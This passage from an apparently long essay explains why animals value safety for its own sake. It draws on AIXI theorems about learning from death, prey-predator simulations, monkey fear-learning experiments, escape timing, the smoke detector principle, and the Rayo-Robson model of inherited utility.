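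Martin and colleagues proved that the true risky environment never gains weight relative to its twin, whatever the agent sees. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. They also proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero on the path it takes, however dangerous that path is. In a world with a steady 10 per cent risk, hardly any copy of AIXI would live long enough to get near that limit, so the gradual growth in its confidence, which starts with the first escape, matters more in practice.

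The theorems allow AIXI to keep believing that some actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either walk on safely or jump off a cliff and die. As long as its rewards aren't negative, AIXI never jumps. Walking carries no risk, so surviving the walk is no evidence about the cliff, and AIXI can go on believing that a jump would be fatal. It becomes sure that it is safe only by taking risks and surviving them. A rabbit that keeps away from foxes is in a similar position. Its fear of them lasts because it never tests it, which also means the fear can't have come from testing.

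Hutter has since become less committed to the idea that the missing probability stands for death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that they know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of dying. It could instead reflect ignorance, because a program that stops making predictions may just have no more predictions to make. If so, the theorems have less to do with death than they seem to. But the survivor's problem remains even when a hypothesis explicitly includes death. The hypothesis that the bird kills one time in ten still loses a tenth of its relative weight with every escape.

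### A simulation of inherited fear

If animals can't learn to avoid what kills them, we might expect evolution to supply the missing signal. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025, since revised) tested this with simulated prey and predators. Both are discs that move around a square arena. Prey eat food, predators eat prey, and animals with enough energy may reproduce.

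Each newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn from scratch how to move. It inherits only four numbers, which determine what it finds rewarding. At each moment, a prey animal receives the reward

*An* + 0.01*Bm* + 0.1*Cp* + 0.1*Dq*.

Here *n* is the number of food items the animal has just eaten, *m* is how hard it is pushing itself along, and *p* and *q* measure how close the nearest other prey and the nearest predator appear to be. The weights *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* are inherited, with slight mutations from parent to child. If *D* is negative, the animal finds the sight of a nearby predator unpleasant, which Kanagawa and Doya count as fear. The formula contains no penalty for being eaten.

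In the standard set-up, the simulation ran five times with different random seeds. Each run lasted 10.24 million steps, or roughly 470 to 500 generations of prey. All the weights started close to zero. In three runs, most prey ended up with a negative *D*. In the other two, most had a positive *D*, so they were attracted to predators, and they were also strongly attracted to other prey.

Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups served the same purpose as fear in those two runs. Some evidence comes from one of the runs in which fear prevailed, where the prey split into two family lines about halfway through. Members of one line mostly liked both predators and other prey, and gathered in larger groups. Members of the other disliked predators, turned away more sharply when they met one, and were more often alone. The fearful line eventually became more numerous, but both kinds of prey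 persisted in every run.

Kanagawa and Doya start from the premise that prey need an innate fear of predators to survive, because individuals can't learn from death. Yet in two of their five runs, prey that were mostly drawn to predators lasted for hundreds of generations, probably protected by an inherited liking for company. Five runs are too few for the proportion to mean much, but one such run is enough to show that fear isn't the only solution.

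When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators wider mouths, which made them better at catching prey, the prey evolved a stronger dislike of predators and a stronger liking for one another. With plentiful food, however, most prey came to like the sight of predators. This result is less reliable, because extinctions were so common that the analysis included only five of the thirteen runs.

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An animal that hit one lost 10 units of energy, which could kill it if it had little left, but some animals survived three or four collisions. The inherited weights now included one for the sight of a pitfall. In all five runs in which the population survived, this weight became positive, so the animals evolved to like pitfalls. Food had piled up around the pitfalls, and animals that stayed away missed it.

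The paper concludes that hunting by active predators may be a main source of fear. But pitfalls, unlike predators, don't move or multiply. They also kill less reliably and have food around them, and the experiment can't show which of these differences matters.

It also does not show that animals fail to learn from injury. Each animal's neural network receives its energy level as an input, but losing energy does not affect its reward, so an animal that falls into a pit and loses a third of its reserves is not punished. In effect, these animals feel no pain, so they can learn no more from an injury than from death. A proper test would include energy loss in the reward, with an inherited weight. If that weight became negative, the animals might learn to avoid the pits, or to approach them carefully for the food, without evolving any attitude to the sight of them.

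### Learning from the alarm of others

Animals learn about deadly things without dying mainly by watching what happens to others. An animal doesn't need to see or understand a death if it can see that its companions are afraid. *Social learning in humans and other animals*, a review, lists sheep, rats, cats, monkeys, mice and humans among the species that can learn to fear something this way.

In the best-known experiments, monkeys that watch other monkeys react with fear readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers. But a monkey that is terrified of a snake is unlikely to show the same fear of a flower, so observers might learn less about flowers simply because they see less fear. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, solved this problem with video editing. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live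 snake and a large toy one, then replaced the snakes in the picture with either smaller toy snakes or artificial flowers, so the fearful behaviour on the tapes was identical.

Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake watched these tapes in twelve sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after, each monkey had to reach over an object to get food. Monkeys that had watched the snake tapes became slower to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and showed more signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Monkeys that had watched the flower tapes still reached over flowers as quickly as before.

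A second experiment used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time, all twenty monkeys saw both toys, but half saw a monkey that feared the crocodile and ignored the rabbit, and the other half saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear the crocodile but not the rabbit, and the second group learned to fear neither. Frightening films alone therefore don't make monkeys nervous of reptiles, because the second group had seen just as much fear and just as much of the crocodile. In a related experiment, the monkeys learned about as fast when flowers signalled food as when toy snakes did, so they were able to learn about flowers.

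It is unclear what triggers the monkeys' inherited readiness to learn certain fears. The toys were neither slimy nor fast, which counts against some proposals. Cook and Mineka also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys. The monkeys may have been responding to a general reptile shape.

To learn from others, an animal still has to inherit a tendency to find their alarm unpleasant. In experiments by Mineka and Cook, all the observers were distressed when they first watched a frightened monkey. Those that couldn't see the snake soon stopped reacting, while those that could see it continued to show fear. A single session was enough to teach them to fear snakes. The sight of a frightened companion causes distress without prior learning, as the foot shock and the looming disc do.

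Sometimes an animal may also need to have been hurt itself before it reacts to another's pain. In *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, mice froze at the sight of another mouse receiving shocks only if they had received shocks themselves the day before. Another team had found that mice with no such experience froze too, but it used stronger shocks. Inexperienced mice may need to see a more obvious reaction.

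Fear can pass along a chain of observers. One of the two monkeys that Cook and Mineka filmed had grown up in the laboratory and learned its fear of snakes by watching another monkey. But the first monkey in the chain has to learn that fear some other way, perhaps by escaping an attack or seeing a snake kill a companion. Some animals also rarely have others to learn from. An octopus, for example, hatches at about the time its mother dies and spends most of its life alone.

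## Speed and reliability

A rabbit that knows hawks kill, whether it inherited this knowledge or learned it from its companions' alarm, can still die if it takes too long to work out what to do or gets the answer wrong once in a thousand times. Biologists give both dangers as reasons why fear should be built in. The need for speed explains a lot about how animals escape but little about what they care about, which the need for reliability explains somewhat better.

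### The time an attack leaves

A hawk 10 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second reaches its prey in half a second. In that time, the prey has to notice the hawk, choose a response and start moving.

Some animals start to escape within hundredths of a second. Marquart, Tabor and colleagues (2019), in *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish*, filmed six-day-old zebrafish larvae at 1,000 frames a second while a device shook their dish. The larvae bent into a C shape and swam off. The bend began within 12 milliseconds of the jolt in fast escapes and after 16 to 50 milliseconds in slower ones. In a fast escape, a single impulse in a giant nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, sets off the bend, and the signal crosses only three junctions between the sensory cells and the cells that drive the muscles.

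*Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports that mice fleeing from an expanding disc overhead took a median of 0.45 seconds to reach a speed of 40 centimetres a second. When the disc expanded on a screen beside them, they took 1.79 seconds, often because they froze first.

Even easy, deliberate human choices take longer than a mouse's flight from an overhead disc. In *Temporal scaling of human scalp-recorded potentials*, 18 people had up to 1.25 seconds to pick one of two snacks and took 763 milliseconds on average. In *Sweet lies*, women concerned about their weight averaged 1,412 milliseconds on a similar choice.

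| Response | Time taken | How far the hawk flies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva, fast escape | up to 12 ms | up to 0.24 m |
| Zebrafish larva, slower escape | 16–50 ms | 0.3–1 m |
| Mouse, flight from an overhead disc | 450 ms | 9 m |
| Person, choice between two snacks | 763 ms | 15 m |
| Weight-concerned woman, choice of snack | 1,412 ms | 28 m |

An animal that took as long as the snack choosers would be killed before it decided. The mouse wouldn't get far either. If it first saw the hawk at 10 metres, it would reach running speed when the hawk was a metre away. At the mice's median top speed of 71 centimetres a second, it would then run less than 4 centimetres before the hawk reached it. If it saw the hawk at 30 metres, it would have about another second, enough to run 75 centimetres. Even an inherited response only works if the animal spots the danger early or stays close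 to cover.

These times are only roughly comparable. The fish's time ends at the first bend of its body. The mouse's ends when it reaches a fairly brisk run, and includes the quarter of a second in which the disc was still growing. The people choosing snacks were not under attack, and might have chosen faster if they had been. But picking a snack is a simple choice, and comparing several escape routes by where each would lead should take longer.

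### From planning to reaction

An animal usually passes through several stages of danger before a predator strikes. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, describe a scheme by the psychologists Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester that has four stages. In the first, the animal is safe in its nest. In the second, it is foraging where predators might be. In the third, it has detected a predator that is not yet attacking, and in the fourth, the predator is attacking. A rat that sees a cat at a distance freezes, or slips away if it can. When the cat is close, the rat bolts wildly or fights.

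Dean Mobbs and his colleagues looked for a similar change in people in *When Fear Is Near* (2007). Fourteen volunteers in a brain scanner steered a triangle through an on-screen maze. A circle wandered the maze for some seconds, then flashed red and became a predator that chased them. The volunteers knew they would get either one electric shock or three if it caught them. For comparison, they also copied the movements of an earlier chase with no shock at stake.

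While the predator was far away, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps weigh options, was more active. As the predator came closer, activity shifted to the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain that controls freezing and flight in other mammals. The shift was greatest when the volunteers expected three shocks. Volunteers who reported more dread of being caught also had more activity in the midbrain region.

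This fits the idea that planning gives way to older, simpler mechanisms as time runs out, but doesn't prove it. A close predator is both more frightening and more urgent, and either difference could explain the shift. The volunteers also kept steering through the maze, which takes more than reflexes.

A later experiment came closer to isolating the time people have to decide. In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans*, Qi, Hassabis and colleagues (2018) scanned 28 people as they watched a virtual predator creep along a runway towards their triangle. The longer people waited before heading for the exit, the more money they earned. At some point the predator would speed up, and after that nobody could escape, however fast they reacted. People could tell from the predator's colour roughly when to expect the attack. Some predators attacked from far off,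 which left little time to decide, and others crept up close first.

The midbrain and the midcingulate cortex, which helps to control movement, were more active with the early attackers, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which supports memory and planning, were more active with the late attackers. When the penalty was two shocks instead of one, participants left earlier to escape a late attacker, but not an early one. They apparently took less account of the penalty when they had little time to decide.

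The early attackers caught people about twice as often, so they may also have been more frightening. Qi and colleagues left the trials that ended in capture out of their analysis of brain activity, but this wouldn't remove any dread that participants carried over to later trials.

How far reflex replaces planning during rapid escape is open to dispute. In *Functional sophistication in human escape*, Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023) exposed 59 people to 13 kinds of natural threat in virtual reality. Whether and when people fled depended on what the threat was, where it seemed to be heading and how soon it would arrive. When the experimenters changed the situation, people's escape decisions still had some properties of planning and could use new actions. Rapid escape in humans is evidently more than a reflex, at least when people have room to move and can see the danger coming.

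### When the stored response is wrong

Other animals' escapes are also less rigid than they look. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that mice learn where a shelter is within seconds and run straight to it when a threat appears, even if they have to run towards the threat. If there is no shelter, they usually freeze. A crayfish normally escapes by flipping its tail and shooting backwards, but it tends to freeze when it is next to food, since a tail flip would carry it away from the food. Evans and colleagues suggest that an animal works out much of what it needs beforehand and keeps the results "cached and ready to use".

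Stored results save time but can be out of date. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned to press one of four keys for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to answer very quickly, those with long practice pressed the old key more often than the others did, but the groups did not differ when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

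The fish's fast escape has a similar weakness. Zebrafish larvae are attracted to light, and when Marquart and colleagues lit a single spot before jolting the dish, the slower escapes tended to go towards it. The light didn't affect the direction of the fast escapes. Destroying a cluster of about 20 nerve cells on each side of the brain eliminated the slower escapes. So a few milliseconds' delay and a few dozen more cells let a fish use what it sees to choose its direction.

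Tentacled snakes exploit the fast escape reflex of fish. The biologist Kenneth Catania filmed the snakes waiting underwater with their bodies bent into a J. When a fish swims into the bend, the snake twitches part of its body on the opposite side of the fish from its head. The fish reflexively turns away from the disturbance and often swims straight towards the snake's mouth. A fish with time to think would do better, but selection has presumably kept the reflex because most attacks come from the direction of the disturbance.

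Panic can also make a flexible response worse. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* describes a follow-up to the maze experiment in which people made more steering errors and reported the most panic when capture was imminent. These errors led to their capture. The panic may have caused the errors or resulted from them.

### Why speed does not explain disliking danger

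The need for speed explains reflexes and stored responses well, but a stored response can serve any goal. Airline pilots memorise the first steps to take if the cabin loses pressure, because they might pass out before they finish reading the instructions. A pilot who puts on an oxygen mask from memory need not dislike low pressure for its own sake. He wants to stay conscious so that he can land the aircraft, and he would take the mask off if he learned that the alarm was faulty.

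In the same way, a rabbit that wanted only to have offspring could decide in advance to run for the nearest burrow whenever a shadow spread over the grass, or it could inherit a reflex to bolt. Either way, it would escape as quickly as a rabbit that hated shadows. The people who had practised the old keys show how a stored response differs from a value. Under pressure they pressed the wrong key, but with a little more time they pressed the right one, so they had no attachment to the old key itself.

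Removing a response's goal tests more directly whether the response still depends on it. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, participants learned which responses earned a particular outcome, then heard that this outcome had lost its value and that they should withhold those responses. The researchers varied how much time people had to do so. The study reports different results from this kind of test and the kind that swaps the correct responses, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either alone.

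Speed may favour storing values as well as actions. An animal that treats a hawk's shadow as bad doesn't have to think about hawks, death and litters, and can still choose between two burrows. This is quicker than a full plan and more flexible than a reflex. But a stored value can also be a means to an end. A chess player knows that losing her queen would be bad without calculating how she would then lose the game. She still gives the queen up gladly when she sees a forced win, and doesn't mourn it. So the need for speed doesn't explain why an animal would value something for its own sake.

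### The smoke detector principle

The argument from reliability starts with the fact that missing a real danger is usually much worse than reacting to a false one. People put up with many false alarms from burnt toast because the whole household could die if a smoke detector stayed silent during a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that natural selection should have tuned the body's defences in the same way.

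Suppose an antelope hears a noise that may or may not be a lion. Let *p* be the probability that it is a lion, *C* the cost of running away and *L* the loss if there is a lion and the antelope stays. For simplicity, assume that running away gives complete protection. If the antelope runs, it pays *C* in any case. If it stays, it loses *L* with probability *p*, which is an expected loss of *pL*. Running is therefore better when *pL* > *C*, or

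*p* > *C*/*L*.

An antelope that may be near a lion has to make a similar comparison to the bird with the crow near her nest. In Nesse's example, running uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the antelope should run whenever the chance of a lion is more than 100/10,000, or 1 per cent.

If running away saves the antelope only half the time, running avoids only half the loss, and the threshold rises to 2 per cent. Calories are also an odd measure of what an animal loses by being eaten, but the same calculation can be done in offspring. A rabbit that can expect four more young and loses 0.002 of one by breaking off a meal should bolt if the chance of death is above 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000.

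Nesse says 99 per cent of the responses in his example will be false alarms, but this is true only of responses to noises exactly on the threshold. Suppose half the noises that make the antelope run have a 1 per cent chance of being a lion and the other half have a 21 per cent chance. The average is then 11 per cent, so 89 per cent of its flights are false alarms, even though it is behaving exactly as it should.

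Nesse applies the same reasoning to pain, fever, vomiting and coughing. If these defences go off too easily, or more strongly than a case requires, that would help explain why doctors can usually suppress them without harming the patient. Suppressing them does sometimes cause harm, as when a patient takes too much cough suppressant after surgery and gets pneumonia. The medical evidence fits the theory, but it would also fit if these defences were just crude.

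Better information reduces false alarms, but it takes time to get. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts an example by Nesse and colleagues in which an impala hears a sound behind a bush, too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be clearly a lion. The impala could investigate before deciding what to do, but a lion might attack in the meantime.

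In the lion example, whether the impala should look before running depends on *p*, the probability that a lion is there. Suppose that looking always reveals the truth, but that the delay gives any lion a 20 per cent chance of a successful attack. If there is a lion, an impala that looks first loses an expected 2,100 calories (20 per cent of 10,000, plus 100 for running). If there is no lion, it loses nothing. The expected loss from looking is therefore 2,100*p* calories, compared with 100 for running at once. The impala should look first if *p* is below about 4.8 per cent and run at once if it is higher.

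If the lion is closer, so that the delay gives it a 90 per cent chance of catching the impala, the expected loss from looking when a lion is present rises to 9,100 calories. The impala should then run without looking whenever *p* is above about 1.1 per cent. Looking becomes less useful as an attack leaves less time, and the best policy gets closer to bolting at every suspicious noise.

### Small errors over a lifetime

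An animal has to judge danger correctly again and again. Suppose it meets 1,000 possible threats in its life and has a 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal misjudgement each time. It judges correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, which sounds impressive. But its chance of surviving all 1,000 encounters is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance, it would have to make a fatal mistake in only about one encounter in 100,000.

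Ecologists use a formula that gives the same result. Mobbs and colleagues quote it from Steven Lima and Lawrence Dill, who put an animal's chance of being killed at

1 − exp(−α*dT*),

where α is how often it meets predators, *d* is the probability that a meeting kills it and *T* is how long it spends at risk. A thousand expected meetings with a 0.1 per cent risk make α*dT* equal to 1. The chance of being killed is then about 63 per cent, and the chance of surviving 37 per cent. The formula also shows that an animal can protect itself by meeting fewer predators or by spending less time in the open, as well as by escaping better.

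The calculation assumes that every animal runs the same risk at every encounter. If one animal in ten had a 1 per cent risk each time and the others had none, the average risk at the first encounter would still be 0.1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the animals would survive. Errors kill the most animals when any animal can make one at any time, through a moment's distraction or a bad guess.

Longer chains of reasoning give more opportunities for error. A rabbit that runs from a shadow only for the sake of future litters has to infer that the shadow is a hawk, that the hawk may attack, that the attack could kill it, and that death would prevent further litters. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, it gets all four right about 99.6 per cent of the time. If every error were fatal, its chance of surviving 1,000 shadows would be about 2 per cent. Most errors are not fatal,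 because most shadows are not hawks, but a rabbit that fears the shadow itself still has fewer steps to get wrong.

### Would a good reasoner be just as careful?

A good reasoner can apply the smoke detector principle without an aversion to danger. A rabbit that wanted only to have litters, and knew *p*, *C* and *L*, would flee at the same threshold as a rabbit with well-tuned fears. It could work out the threshold once and remember it. Missed threats do more harm than false alarms, which explains why animals should be jumpy, but not why they should dislike danger for its own sake.

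This objection is sound if the rabbit knows *p*, but small probabilities of death are among the hardest things for an animal to estimate. To be fairly sure that a kind of noise carries less than a 1 per cent risk, the rabbit would need about 300 encounters without an attack, because even at a 1 per cent risk it would survive 300 encounters about 5 per cent of the time. If the risk were above the threshold, the rabbit would probably die before reaching 300.

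People have trouble with rare events even when they risk only a small loss. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let some people learn about gambles by drawing as many sample outcomes as they liked, and gave others a written description of the odds. Those who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than the odds implied. This was partly because they drew few samples, so many saw the rare outcome less often than expected, or never. An event with a 1 per cent probability has an 86 per cent chance of not appearing in 15 samples.

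Underestimating danger can also do much more harm than overestimating it. With Nesse's numbers, an animal that overestimates the danger loses at most the 100 calories it uses on a needless flight, while one that underestimates it can lose up to 9,900 calories more than it would have used by running. A poor judge of risk should therefore err well on the side of caution. A reasoner that knew how bad its estimates were could add a safety margin. But to choose the right margin, it would need to know how often such estimates had turned out to be fatal, which it cannot learn from its own experience.

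Disliking the shadow itself would avoid the problem, since a rabbit can see a shadow without estimating its chances of dying. It then only has to weigh its dislike of the shadow against its liking for the clover. Selection can make the dislike strong enough to reflect the average risk that shadows posed to the rabbit's ancestors.

When a hawk is overhead, a reflex with a low trigger would protect a rabbit as well as a dislike of danger would. The dislike is more useful beforehand, when the rabbit is deciding whether to feed in the open or beside the hedge, because it can apply to choices for which no reflex exists. Reliability is therefore some reason for animals to dislike danger for its own sake, but speed is not. This reason applies only to animals that judge deadly risks poorly, which probably includes all of them.

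Animals adjust their aversion to danger, which would otherwise make them too timid where predators were scarce. Evans and colleagues report that many species stop fleeing from a threatening sight that repeatedly proves harmless, and that others become quicker to flee after predators have approached them several times. Some do both over different periods. Animals seem to have evolved to start out cautious and to revise that caution somewhat with experience.

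### The price of fear

Caution is only worth having if it puts little strain on an animal, and lasting fear can be a much greater strain than one sprint. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review, notes that an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interferes with everything else an animal has to do and damages the body over time.

A field experiment on song sparrows in western Canada measured how fear of predators affects breeding. Predators also reduce the number of young by eating them, so Liana Zanette, Michael Clinchy and colleagues protected the nests with electric fences and netting to isolate the effect of fear. Through the breeding season they played recordings of predators near some nests and of harmless animals near others. Sparrows that heard predators produced 40 per cent fewer young that year. They laid fewer eggs, fewer of these hatched and more of the nestlings died.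 The frightened parents spent less time on the eggs and brought less food.

Suppose a sparrow would otherwise raise three young this year and can expect four more in later years. A 40 per cent reduction would mean 1.2 fewer young this year. If her fear only helped keep her alive, it would have to lower her risk of death by 30 percentage points to make up for that loss. In practice, it may also protect her brood, for example by making her visit the nest less often when a crow is watching.

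The sparrows weren't necessarily too fearful by nature, since the sound of a hawk usually means a hawk where they live. Their fear was useless in the experiment because the sounds came from loudspeakers. The experiment shows how much harm a long run of false alarms can do, and so why selection doesn't favour ever more fear.

If fear has drawbacks, animals should tend to lose it where there is nothing to be afraid of. Visitors to remote islands have often noted how tame the animals are. In the Galápagos in 1835, Charles Darwin pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. William Cooper, Alexander Pyron and Theodore Garland later compared how close a person could get to lizards of 66 species before they ran. Island species let people get closer than mainland species did, and closer still on islands further from the mainland.

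Island lizards might have learned that they have little to fear, but inheritance is a better explanation for at least one animal, the northern quoll, a marsupial predator no bigger than a cat. To save some quolls in northern Australia from poisonous cane toads, conservationists moved them in 2003 to an island without dingoes or cats. Thirteen generations later, Chris Jolly and colleagues tested island and mainland quolls, along with offspring that each group had produced in captivity. The mainland quolls avoided the smell of dingoes and cats, as did their captive-born young, which had never met either, whereas the island quolls and their captive-born young did not avoid it.

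Thirteen generations is a short time to lose a fear of predators, which suggests that fearful quolls on the island left fewer descendants because they missed meals or matings. But chance can also change a small population quickly, and the quolls that founded the colony may not have been typical. Either way, an inherited fear of predators apparently needs continual selection to persist.

### A separate system for fear

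An animal that explores needs enough fear to stay alive, but not so much that it learns nothing. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Pranav Mahajan, Ben Seymour and colleagues used simulations to test whether animals benefit from keeping fear separate from the rest of what they learn.

The simulated learners searched a grid for a reward, and some squares caused pain. An ordinary learner combines pain and reward into a single estimate of how good each action is, so a large enough reward later can outweigh an early injury. Mahajan and colleagues gave some of their learners a second memory, which recorded only where pain was likely and pushed them to withdraw from those places. A weight determined how strongly this push affected their choices.

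When the weight was fixed, a stronger push kept the learners safer but made them slower to find the reward. They did best with a flexible weight that was high while they were uncertain about what would happen and fell as the results became predictable. This let them avoid much of the pain at the start, when they knew least, without becoming permanently timid. When people did a simple task in which they had to approach or withdraw, a model with a flexible weight accounted well for their choices and how quickly they made them.

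These results support the idea that fear is more than a low score in a general calculation of gains and losses. They do not show that a separate fear system prevents death, because the simulated learners survived every injury and could learn from it. The programmers also gave the learners a signal that certain squares hurt, whereas a wild animal has to inherit such a signal.

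## What the lineage knows and the individual does not

A rabbit may meet a few dozen hawks in its life, but its ancestors met them over many thousands of generations. Inherited tastes and fears may preserve some of this experience. Economists have used this idea to explain why animals value anything besides offspring, and to work out how strong such values should be.

### Too few offspring to learn from

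An animal that wanted only offspring, and was born knowing nothing about what produces them, could try different ways of living and count its young, but Robson points out that it would have too few young to learn much this way. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a small example. Option A produces two young with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these odds reversed. An animal tries each option once, then always chooses the one that produced more young, picking at random if they tie. It will end up with B, the worse option, one time in three.

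An animal born with a taste for A always chooses A and has 1.67 young on average. An animal that experiments has 1.56 on average from its final choice. With this difference, the first type doubles in number relative to the second in about ten generations.

Inheriting the right action would work too, if the world stayed the same. In Robson and Robalino's main example, an animal chooses which foods to look for and where to look. The value of a balanced diet lasts for many generations, but the best place to find berries may change within weeks, too fast for selection to act on. The animal therefore does best if it inherits a utility function over foods and learns for itself where to find them, because it can then use both its ancestors' experience and its own. This is their explanation for why utility functions exist at all.

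### Two signals and four cases

Rayo and Robson turn this idea into a model in which the animal's own information can be better or worse than what it inherits. The animal chooses an action *x*, and its fitness *y* depends on *x* and on some fact about the world, σ. Two signals give imperfect information about σ. The first, *s*, concerns things that stay the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food to a primate. The second, *t*, concerns local conditions, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks.

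A lineage knows things only in the sense that many generations of survival and death have left information in its genes. The signal *s* stands for that information. In the model, the best action depends on both *s* and *t*. What an animal should want, so that it chooses this action, depends on whether it knows *s* as well as *t* and whether its wants can change with *t*.

| | Wants can change with local conditions | Wants are fixed |
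|---|---|---|
| **Animal knows *s* and *t*** | Wanting only offspring is optimal, and so is being an automaton | Wanting only offspring is optimal |
| **Animal knows only *t*** | Being an automaton is optimal | The animal must want something besides offspring |

An animal that knows both signals only needs to want offspring, because it can work out the best action itself. If instead its wants can change with every local detail, it can be a hard-wired automaton that wants only to perform the best action.

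In the last case, however, an animal that knows only *t* and wants only offspring will act the same way whatever *s* is. The best action changes with *s*, so the animal can choose the best action for at most one value of *s*. For any other value, selection would favour an animal that also wanted something else.

Rayo and Robson think this case describes humans best. Nobody is born knowing that children benefit when their parents have compatible immune systems, but people with such immune systems seem to smell good to each other. Human wants change somewhat with local conditions. For example, a cold drink is more pleasant when we are hot. But we don't have a separate built-in want for every situation.

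### How far to keep from a predator

The simplest version of the model shows how strong the extra want should be. Suppose a rabbit is grazing near a resting fox. Let *x* be the distance it keeps and σ the distance that would be best for its fitness. If it goes too close, the fox may catch it, and if it stays too far away, it misses good grass. Let its fitness be

*y* = −(*x* − σ)²,

which is highest, at zero, when the rabbit keeps exactly the right distance.

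Both signals are estimates of σ. They are right on average, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. Their variances, or average squared errors, are *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by its variance. With no other information about σ, the best choice is an average of the signals, weighted by precision:

*x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ = (1/*v*ₛ) / (1/*v*ₛ + 1/*v*ₜ).

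So λ is the lineage's share of the total precision. A rabbit that wanted only offspring, and knew only *t*, would keep *t* metres away. To correct this, suppose it also dislikes being at any distance other than *s*, and that *k* measures how strong this dislike is. Its expected utility is then

−(*x* − *t*)² − *v*ₜ − *k*(*x* − *s*)².

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

*x* = (*t* + *ks*) / (1 + *k*).

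This equals the best choice when *k*/(1 + *k*) = λ, which means that *k* = λ/(1 − λ). The utility function that produces the best choice is therefore

*U* = *y* − [λ/(1 − λ)] (*x* − *s*)².

The weight λ/(1 − λ) is also equal to *v*ₜ/*v*ₛ, the variance of the rabbit's signal divided by the variance of the lineage's.

Suppose the inherited signal indicates a distance of 30 metres, with a variance of 1, and the rabbit's own impression of this sleepy-looking fox indicates 10 metres, with a variance of 4. Then λ = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, the added term has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the rabbit should keep 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 metres away. The table shows how the rabbit arrives at 26 metres, leaving out the constant *v*ₜ.

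| Distance | Fitness, as the rabbit judges it | Built-in term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | −1,600 | −1,600 |
| 20 m | −100 | −400 | −500 |
| 26 m | −256 | −64 | −320 |
| 30 m | −400 | 0 | −400 |

As far as the rabbit can tell, keeping 26 metres away is bad for its fitness, but it does so because it dislikes being closer. It dislikes this for its own sake, so the dislike would remain even if the rabbit learned that it could have no more litters. Such a rabbit would have nothing left to gain from grazing closer, so it would keep the full 30 metres away.

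Now suppose the rabbit has watched this fox for weeks and its own signal has a variance of only 0.01. Then λ is about 0.0099, the weight of the built-in term falls to 0.01, and the rabbit keeps about 10.2 metres away. It behaves almost the same as a rabbit that wants only offspring.

Only the ratio of the variances affects the answer. Signals with variances this small would almost never disagree by 20 metres, but with variances of 100 and 400 such a disagreement would be common, and the rabbit should still keep 26 metres away.

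In the first example, a rabbit that followed only its own signal would have an average squared error of 4, compared with 1 for a rabbit that always kept 30 metres away. Using both signals reduces the error to 0.8. Most of the improvement comes from the inherited signal, but the rabbit's own signal still helps.

The result doesn't depend on this particular fitness function. Rayo and Robson prove that, under fairly general conditions, a utility function that adds a suitable function of the action and *s* to fitness produces the best choice. The conditions include that each action has diminishing returns and that higher values of either signal indicate higher values of σ. They also note other ways to write the same utility function, including some that leave out offspring. The model therefore shows only that wanting offspring alone would be worse, not that animals want offspring as well as safety.

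### Built-in value and ignorance

How strongly an animal should be built to value an outcome depends on what the animal knows, as well as on how much the outcome affects its fitness. An outcome can matter enormously and still need no built-in value if the animal understands its importance. In the example, the fox is equally dangerous to both rabbits, but the built-in dislike should be 400 times as strong in the rabbit that knows less about the fox.

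The weight of the built-in term depends on how poor the animal's own information is compared with the lineage's. If the inherited signal were also poor, with a variance of 400, the first rabbit's built-in term would have a weight of only 0.01, even though the rabbit would know no more about the fox than before.

Importance still affects the strength of a preference. If every mistake about distance did ten times as much harm, both terms of the utility function would be ten times as large. The rabbit would keep the same distance from the fox but would give up more of other things, such as time with a mate, to do so. In the abstract of a 2013 version of the paper, Rayo and Robson call the common view "incomplete" and make the strength of a preference depend on both the outcome's significance and the individual's ignorance of it. In the abstract of the April 2014 revision, they call it "inaccurate"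 and mention only ignorance. The main conclusion is the same, but the earlier wording fits the example better.

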